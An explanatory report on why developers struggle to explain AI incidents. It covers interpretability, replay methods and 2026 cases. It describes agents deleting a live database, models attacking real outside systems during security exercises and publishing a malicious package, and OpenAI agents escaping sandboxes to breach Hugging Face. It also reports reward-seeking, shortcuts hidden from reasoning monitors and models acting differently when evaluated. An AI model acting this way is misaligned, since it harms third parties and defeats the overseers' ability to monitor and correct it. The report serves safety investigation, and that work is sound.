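# AI incidents that the developer itself cannot explain

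## What does it mean for a developer to be unable to explain its own model?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that keeps a public register of AI incidents, defines one as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system harms people, property, the environment or legal rights, or disrupts critical infrastructure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a guide to investigating such incidents, uses the same definition. The developer is the company that trains and controls the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It can often, but not always, work out why its model did what it did. An incident is unexplained if the developer has no tested account of why the model acted as it did, even if it knows exactly what happened.

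An account counts as tested once someone has used it to make a prediction, for instance that the behavior will stop when a suspected cause goes away, and has checked whether the prediction holds. Testing matters because anyone can produce a plausible story after the fact, and a model will write one on request.

When a developer cannot explain its own model, outsiders have few other sources of explanation. Regulators and customers who cannot examine the model are in expert dependence: they must rely on another party's judgment because they cannot check it themselves. Developers now give AI systems much of their coding and a growing share of their research, so their own staff may come to depend on their models in the same way.

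### How a model comes to behave as it does

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but the developers of a generative AI system cannot say precisely why it chooses one word over another. The difference comes from how developers make these systems.

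A language model is a neural network, which Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes as a chain of many simple mathematical operations on strings of numbers that represent words. The model's weights are the billions of adjustable numbers in those operations. They start out random, and training consists of adjusting them.

Pretraining comes first, on an enormous body of text. Given the start of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word). The error is usually L = −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. L is about 2.3 if p is 10% and about 0.7 if p is 50%. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would change L, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers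 L. After trillions of words, the network predicts text well and has learned grammar, facts and programming languages.

Fine-tuning repeats this arithmetic on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically good answers to users' requests. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task without being given an answer, and its attempt receives a score called the reward signal. The program then adjusts the weights to make behavior that scored well more likely. Developers call these later stages post-training, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment, notes that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

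The training procedure is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning class often have to write their own backpropagation code, but adds that nobody can survey the finished network. The developer picks the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and Amodei compares the rest to growing a plant on a trellis. If the resulting model has a bad habit, that habit lies in the joint effect of a vast number of weights, not in any line of code an engineer wrote.

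A model can also learn a behavior that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. The company trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style. Staff didn't know that the signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT then began mentioning them in conversations where the reward had never applied.

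People write some of what steers a model. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer puts in front of every conversation, and scaffolding is the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. When xAI's chatbot Grok started raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, the company blamed a change to the system prompt, as Ezell and colleagues recount. Somebody could find that line and remove it, but a behavior the model learned isn't written in a line that anyone could find.

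### Four parts of an explanation

Suppose a company that handles bookings for dental clinics uses an agent, a model that takes actions such as running code or using websites over many steps. An employee asks the agent to clear out some old test records. The agent deletes the live database, and the backups are lost too.

An investigator will first look for the sequence of events in the transcript, the stored record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results. It might show that the agent's login for the test system failed, that the agent searched nearby files and found a more powerful access key, and that it used this key in a delete command that reached the live system. That record would settle which clinics lost which appointments and how much the company can rebuild, but only if someone kept it. Ezell and colleagues noted that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by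 default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no storage at all.

Something close to this story happened in April 2026, when a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of reservations and customer records.

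To predict whether the behavior will happen again, an investigator also needs to know what conditions trigger it. The investigator can find them by rerunning the task many times, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the agent deletes live data in 14 of 200 reruns when its login fails and it has access to a key with more permissions, and in none of 200 when that key is absent. The developer could then warn every customer with a similar setup. But it should not promise that the agent is safe without the key, because zero deletions in 200 reruns is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%, which would mean many deletions for an agent that runs a million times a week.

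Many of the conditions behind the PocketOS incident lay outside the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that the founder put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decisions. The hosting provider let one command wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups sat on that same volume, and access tokens worked across environments. Closing those gaps protects the data whatever the model does, but it doesn't change how the model tends to act, and another customer will have different gaps.

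The question about training is where the tendency came from. Suppose the developer finds a batch of reinforcement learning tasks in which the model had to clean up throwaway systems under a time limit. Deleting whatever was in the way scored well because nothing on those systems was worth keeping. To test whether these tasks caused the tendency, the developer trains a copy of the model without them. If the deletions stop, the developer knows which of its other models to worry about (all those trained on the same tasks) and what to change before training the next one. The discovery may come too late for a model already in training. GPT-5.5, for example, had the goblin habit because its training started before OpenAI found the source.

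Developers can often explain their model's behavior only in part. An April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. Ezell and colleagues cite this as a case where the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. As worded, OpenAI's explanation is a hypothesis, which a developer could test by retraining the model with one change left out at a time.

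The mechanism is what happens inside the network between the request and the delete command. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a running model's activations as long lists of numbers that people cannot easily decode. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from this internal activity. In the dental case, it might show that the network had represented the live system as a test system, or that it had represented the system correctly and produced the delete command anyway. The transcript could look identical in both cases, but the first calls for clearer labels or better training in telling systems apart, while the second calls for a much more serious response.

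Whether a fix will last may also depend on the mechanism. If retraining eliminates deletions in the developer's tests, the model may have lost the tendency, or it may have learned to avoid deletions only in situations that resemble a test. The second possibility is a realistic concern. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity suggested that it believed it was being evaluated, although its written output did not mention this.

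PocketOS's founder, posting as lifeof_jer, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, when asked about the incident, listed the specific safety rules it had broken. The list may well be right, but the model generated it afterward, and it doesn't explain why the agent broke those rules. The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before or between its actions, is better evidence because it dates from the time of the act. However, Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the reasoning that actually produces the action. They are similarly cautious about the inside of the model when they sort causes. Alongside "system" factors (training and design) and "contextual" ones (the task, the tools, the inputs), they list "cognitive errors", which they define as observable flaws in behavior, such as overlooking an input.

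Some investigators already treat these questions separately. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) first published a report on what happened when models in its security tests took unsanctioned actions against real people, and later published an inquiry into why the most serious attempt occurred.

### Opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, the steps that matter for understanding or justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was describing computer simulations, which run too fast and are too complex for any group of people to retrace.

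*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies the idea to AI. It concludes that opacity is relative to a person, so the dental company may not know something that the developer can find out because it has access to the weights. It also uses "impossible" in a practical sense, since what is impossible depends on limits of time, money and computing power, which can all change.

What counts as relevant also varies. Humphreys observed that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to include. Likewise, a developer does not need to follow every multiplication to explain why its model deleted a database. Large models are always opaque to everyone in Humphreys's sense, yet people still explain some incidents well enough to prevent the next one. Opacity leaves an incident unexplained only when the unknown elements are the ones needed to answer the question.

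A developer can have a full copy of its model's weights and activations and still be unable to explain the model. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar case, a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. Humphreys later wrote of the "representational opacity" of neural networks, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains partly as the inability of anyone to tell how a network represents its subject. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the investigator's limits, which would mean that more capable investigators could not remove it.

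### Three reasons why nobody knows

Sometimes a developer cannot explain what its model did because nobody has looked yet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a Claude model's intrusion into an outside party's systems in January 2026, which came to light only in August because the company's first scan had missed the transcripts. Staff time and computing power can fix this kind of ignorance. The blogger James Henry (2026) makes the same point about a model's internal activity in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, using the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face as an example. He argues that the fact that nobody examined this activity does not show that nobody could have. But the developer may lose the chance to look if it no longer has the model or the records in usable form.

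Sometimes people look for an explanation and current methods are not good enough to find one. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift toward work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's team, reported a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. Its working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Knowing what individual neurons respond to is still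 some way from knowing why an agent chose the wrong key hours into a task, but the hypothesis is a reason not to treat today's limits as permanent.

A special concern with AI-led development is that there may never have been a person who knew the reasons behind the work. An investigation normally begins by asking people who designed the reward signal, why certain tasks were included, and what the team tried and rejected. OpenAI could at least say what its Nerdy reward was for. But suppose that in the dental clinic example, one AI agent wrote the clean-up tasks, another wrote the script that scored them, a third reviewed both, and an employee approved a one-page summary. Investigators would have all the files, but no person would ever have known the reasons for the choices in them.

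Staff turnover is a milder problem, because a person who has left did once understand the work and may still be reachable. Division of labor is also milder, because although no single engineer understands a whole airliner, someone understands each part, and the group can pool what its members know. With AI-led development, there may be parts that no member of the group has ever understood. Humphreys partly anticipated this by distinguishing a "hybrid" scenario, where people work with science that machines partly carry out, from an "automated" one, where machines do all of it. Humphreys noted that in the hybrid case, people build their representations to suit both the computer and the human reader. When the work can proceed without any human reading it, there is less pressure to keep it readable.

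Staff can often go back and study what the AI systems made, in which case the developer lacks an explanation only because nobody has looked yet. But reconstructing the reasons behind months of machine work may take longer than a crisis allows, and if staff give that work to a model too, they are depending on one AI system's judgment about another.

### Unexplained, undisclosed, uncontained

A developer may be able to explain an incident that the public cannot. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in 2025, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public advisories describe what happened, but according to Ezell and colleagues they omit the details needed to determine how and why the agent complied. Microsoft may have a full explanation, or it may have blocked the attack without one. Outsiders cannot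 tell from advisories like these whether a developer lacks an explanation or has not disclosed it. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

Containment is a separate matter. It means limiting harm by stopping, isolating or restricting a model, whether or not anyone knows the cause. The dental company can revoke the agent's access keys within a minute without understanding what went wrong. A developer might also know exactly which training tasks caused a fault while thousands of customers are still running the faulty version. OpenAI knew where GPT-5.5's goblins came from and said so publicly, but still had to rely on a written instruction to suppress them because the habit was already in the weights.

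## How do developers trace the cause of a model's behavior, and where do the methods fail?

### How OpenAI found the goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users told OpenAI that the model had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI did not pursue the matter for a few months.

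Mentions of the creatures then jumped more sharply with GPT-5.4, and staff looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore mentioned about 78 times as often per response with that personality as without it. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread much more evenly.

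The Nerdy personality could have caused the goblin mentions in two ways. Users who chose it got a system prompt telling the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might have been enough to make it mention goblins. Or the model might have learned the habit when OpenAI trained it for the personality. The company thought the prompt explained part of the pattern, but staff suspected the training because mentions had been growing from one model to the next.

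To check, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks earn higher scores whatever words the model uses. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It tended to score the answers with those words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That figure doesn't measure how large the advantage was in each dataset.

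This did not explain why the model also mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

It also described a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for later fine-tuning. If playful answers score well and some of them mention goblins, the model learns from those examples to mention goblins more often, and the next batch contains even more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

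This is a good explanation because several of its steps could have turned out to be false. The Nerdy reward might not have favored mentions of goblins, or the fine-tuning data might have contained hardly any. But OpenAI did not report the most direct test, which would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward. Goblin mentions fell after the company retired the personality in mid-March 2026, but that removed a system prompt and did not change the weights. OpenAI then removed the reward signal from training and filtered the creature words from the data. Because it did both, even a successor that never mentioned goblins would not show which change mattered more.

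OpenAI published its findings on April 29, 2026, more than five months after it first noticed the pattern, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Conditions for the investigation were unusually favorable because a word like "goblin" is easy to count, ChatGPT's traffic supplied plenty of examples, and staff knew what the Nerdy reward was for. Investigators would have much less evidence if a coding agent deleted a live database once in many thousands of runs.

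### The records an investigator needs

OpenAI could run its audit because it still had the answers from training and the scores they had received. Ezell and colleagues describe more generally which records to keep. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from an airline's organization and supervision down to mistakes in the cockpit. For AI agents, they propose a similar chain of system, contextual and cognitive factors. Investigators can draw a hypothesis from each link, and the framework lists the records that would let them test it.

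The activity log should cover every component of the agent, including the scaffolding. Suppose that, in the dental clinic example, the hosting service returned a warning before the deletion. An investigator would need to know whether the model ignored the warning or the scaffolding never passed it on, because different people are responsible for those faults and the fixes differ. A log of only the model's output wouldn't show which one happened.

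Investigators also need access to the system and its documentation, including the exact model version, the settings that control randomness in its output, and a change log covering training data, training methods and scaffolding. Ezell and colleagues point out that reconstructing an incident may require the same model version in the same environment. Investigators also need to know what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and what state the tool was in before, during and after the incident. The clinic, not the developer, may hold some of these records.

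Keeping all logs would be expensive and bad for privacy, since they contain customers' data. As a compromise, the framework would store logs for longer where an incident would be more likely or more severe, such as when an agent helps people with financial decisions. But even a developer with its own transcripts, training data and weights can still fail to find the cause of an incident, and Ezell and colleagues describe the understanding of why agents fail as still limited.

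### Reading what the model wrote

Anthropic investigated how its models had broken into outsiders' systems during security exercises. In the case that worried it most, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a "capture the flag" task, which requires breaking into a practice system to retrieve a piece of secret text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's live database.

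The transcript shows nearly 1,900 actions by the model, in order. The chain of thought also seemed to explain them, because the model repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was a simulation. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. By September the company had changed its view, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

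Anthropic took the results that Mythos 5's actions had returned during the incident, such as web pages and server responses, and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognize the evidence, but it explained most of it away during the task.

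Investigators can also question the model by cutting off the transcript at some point, inserting a question and seeing how it answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. Within about 200 more actions, that share had fallen to about 15%. The wording of the question also mattered. When investigators described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, the model admitted possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise.

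Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in a similar exercise, was just as inconsistent about whether it had permission. It answered yes in 75% of samples when asked whether it was authorized. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that it did not cover such a system. Such answers are weak evidence of what led a model to act, because the questions can prompt reasoning it hadn't done before.

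Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the shortcuts the model admitted would have concluded that the penalty had solved most of the problem.

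This result is unsurprising because a model can avoid a penalty on what it writes either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it, and in the second case it still gets the reward for finishing the task. Ezell and colleagues note that Baker and colleagues had reported a similar effect in 2025, when they found that strong penalties for reasoning about cheating can lead models to hide it. Google gives its own result as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

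A developer that follows this rule may still lose the evidence as models improve, because a model that needs fewer written steps leaves investigators less to read. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Replaying the incident with changes

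Reruns that change one thing at a time, as in the dental example, don't depend on the model's own account. Investigators can also start these reruns partway through a transcript, just before the action they want to explain.

Anthropic used replays to test its July explanation. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed everything was simulated, then evidence of a real internet should have made it stop. Investigators went back to when the model was about to commit to publishing the package and edited the preceding results to look more real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the practice environment stayed at about 45%.

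The model's beliefs still mattered. When the investigators added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The July account was therefore too simple, but it had some basis, because the model stopped attacking the real target only when it was certain, rather than strongly suspicious, that the host was real.

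The same method gave a different answer for Opus 4.7, whose behavior depended on whether anyone had told it that the target was off limits. The model had already written that its target was a real company, and adding a registration record that showed an established business made little difference. It acted against the target in about 69% of replays without the record and 67% with it. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read and changed nothing. A firmer note in the user's instructions reduced the rate to zero.

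Replays of Mythos 5 also pointed to a cause that could not be identified from the transcript alone. Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction that it would otherwise follow.

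Replays sometimes show that a model behaved better in the original transcript than it usually would. In another of the exercises, an internal research model broke into a third party's systems, then recognized the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment for up to ten further actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of cases. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each later stretch of ten actions, it would have had a roughly even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

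In a replay, another Claude model has to simulate the outside servers, and it can't do so perfectly. The replay also restarts with the earlier transcript in place, so a model may misbehave partly because it is continuing misbehavior already in the transcript. Models also did much of the scoring, and staff could not check all of it by hand. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage, since a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other.

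Even a perfect replay would reveal only the trigger, not why training produced a model that reacts to it this way.

### Looking for the cause in training

Searching the training data worked for the goblin habit because investigators could look for the word "goblin", read the examples that contained it and compare their scores. No keyword identifies the tendency that Anthropic found in Mythos 5, which it calls biased reasoning. The model tends to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and a search has to pick out examples of that from an enormous number of ordinary arguments.

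Anthropic examined its production models and their training data back to the Claude 4 series. It found instances of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning. If the reward signal had been directly strengthening biased reasoning, these instances would be expected to become more frequent as training went on, but they did not. The company found no definitive root cause.

A search of the training data can find suspicious examples that had no effect, since the data contains some of almost everything. It can also miss the examples that caused the behavior, because behavior learned in one setting may appear in another that looks unrelated. Someone who had investigated only mentions of goblins that appeared without the Nerdy prompt would have had little reason to look at the reward for a personality that most users never selected.

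Retraining is the stronger test because it changes only the suspected cause. But training a frontier model takes months and a large share of a company's computing power, so developers won't repeat the whole process for every suspicion. If they instead retrain a smaller model or repeat only the later stages, they have to assume that the full model would respond the same way.

The cause is harder to find when more than one change could have produced the behavior. Suppose an update included ten changes. Developers can retrain the model ten times, leaving out a different change each time, to find any change that the behavior depends on. But if two of the changes would each have been enough to cause the behavior, removing only one of them won't stop it, so this method will miss both. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, training runs.

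Developers can also add a type of training and measure how the behavior changes. Anthropic found that more alignment training (tasks designed to teach good conduct) during reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. That may explain some of the improvement in its newer models. It doesn't identify what caused the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, because training can reduce a behavior without addressing its original cause.

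### An experiment that isolates one cause

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one from the same run shows how the training in between changed the model, without retraining it from the beginning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers from OpenAI and the safety research organization Apollo Research (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compared checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model to find out whether reinforcement learning makes a model "reward-seeking". Such a model does what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward, even if its developer wants something else.

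Ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that serves the developer from one that serves the grader, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore had to make the model believe that the developer and the grader disagreed. Telling it so in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test.

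Researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

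At the early checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that had learned the opposite did so 24% of the time. At the late checkpoint, after more reinforcement learning, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the model's belief about its grader had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Across 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues also gave checkpoints conflicting documents about the preferences of other authorities, with no grader involved. Responses to these documents stayed flat or changed comparatively little over the run, while the tendency to side with the grader rose. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints are just better at absorbing documents of any kind.

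On the researchers' targeted tests, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. In some transcripts, then, the model acted to please the grader without mentioning it, which a reader would miss.

Even this careful experiment would not fully explain an incident. It identifies reinforcement learning as the cause but doesn't show which tasks or reward signals were responsible. The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that customers used. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on one kind of task and not on another, so an investigator would still have to show that the model was seeking reward during the incident.

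### Looking inside the model

Investigators might be able to use interpretability to find out whether Mythos 5 really took the internet for a simulation. The tool Anthropic used most is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built from two language models. The first turns a snapshot of the target model's internal activity into a written description. The second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

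That reward doesn't require the description to be true as a reader would understand it, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their case studies with other methods. They also tested the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. AI agents with the tool were better at finding the fault than agents without it, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. Because the fault was planted, the agents' answers could be checked against a known cause, which developers don't have after a real incident.

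In the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic examined 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the tool's description of the model's internal activity indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which measures how closely the activity resembles what normally comes before a given word, detected traces of words like "probably" and "perhaps". The traces appeared at 11.6% of positions in the sentences that described a simulation, against 8.2% in comparable text.

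Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic rightly calls this evidence weak. The tool's output can be false, and some of it can be explained without unwritten doubts. The tool described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated at the time, so the description may only have summarized that text. It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 in any sense knew that it was attacking real systems.

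Cases like this are part of why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in the year to December 2026. Lindsey cites a growing need for forensic work after incidents, and the risk that future models' written reasoning will reveal less. The company already runs monitors based on the team's methods for translating internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these methods reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

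Cammarata thinks that researchers gave up too early on understanding models more fully. Much of the field's pessimism came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Almost no neuron in its last layer seemed to have a clear function. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If language models turn out to be as easy to interpret, investigators will have much better evidence for tracing the cause of a model's behavior.

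For now, Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than replays or interpretability, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. This preference is reasonable when the methods agree, but the July explanation came from reading the chain of thought, and researchers needed the less familiar methods to correct it.

### Fixing a problem without fully explaining it

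Preventing the next incident often requires much less than a full explanation. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. A network engineer can close that connection without a theory of biased reasoning. Similarly, replays of Opus 4.7 showed that an explicit prohibition stopped its carelessness, and this finding didn't depend on knowing where in training the carelessness came from.

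Partial explanations also let several parties act at once. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page and sends a user's data to a stranger. The developer can improve how it filters the agent's inputs, and a business can block websites known to carry such text. Both measures help even if neither knows why the model obeyed.

Fixes outside the model, like the ones PocketOS needed, hold however the model reasons. Fixes that rely on the model's own output or conduct are less secure. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and extreme recklessness by reading the chain of thought, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning persuaded the monitor, too, that the environment was simulated. (Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch this kind of behavior reliably.)

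Retraining is the hardest kind of fix to verify, because a model may learn to behave well only where it is tested. Højmark and colleagues explain how this could happen with a reward-seeking model. When trained against a bad habit, the model may learn only what the grader rewards in that setting. A developer that doesn't know what caused the habit can't check for the cause directly, so it has to judge the fix by whether the habit still appears.

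OpenAI can check whether it has eliminated the goblin mentions by counting them in real conversations. Anthropic has to rely on a simulated version of the exercise to test its models' willingness to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of those runs, and its successors Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the results cannot show what the models would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

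## What did developers know, and when, in the incidents of 2026?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day, staff at OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, the OpenAI staff found evidence that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, whose hacking ability it had been testing. By then the attack had been over for a week, and one team at OpenAI had seen warning signs nearly eight weeks earlier.

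OpenAI published a long technical report on August 26, the same day outside investigators published theirs. With both reports, readers can compare what the agents were doing with what OpenAI's staff knew at the time.

### From late May to July 20

OpenAI meant its agents to work separately, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). Many had no internet access. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach a shared store of packages on its internal network.

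On May 12, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, turning the store into a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything. By May 26, some had also exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and several instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not name the team or describe what the team did next.

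A second warning came on June 27, when a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They worked out that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call still advised that the test did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before, but OpenAI did not learn this until July 5.

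The developer found out because the agents' heavy traffic had crashed the store late on July 4. Responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the flaw that had given them administrator rights. A rebuilt store came online on July 6, and cybersecurity tests resumed the next day. The leaders of this response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in late May and other responders had identified it on June 27.

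The fix held for less than 47 hours. Agents reached the internet again early on July 8 and set up a new message board later that day. Between July 11 and July 13, they got into Hugging Face's live systems using login credentials accidentally exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. They ran commands on 41 servers, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

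OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face intrusion almost by chance. On July 19 agents set off an alert by breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and at first staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted the company. OpenAI made the connection partly through evidence from Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

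OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, estimates that the company's current system for monitoring the chain of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Similar monitors already covered many training runs and most internal coding agents in July, but OpenAI was not running them on these tests. The estimate is somewhat generous because OpenAI has improved its monitors since the incident to catch this kind of behavior. Still, many agents wrote openly about what they were doing in text that nobody was reading.

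OpenAI could have acted on the warnings of late May and June 27 without any advance in interpretability. The people making the decisions on July 5 did not have the relevant facts, though some of OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded earlier to these warnings, and it was still reviewing why it had not when it published its report.

### About 1,200 agents

OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

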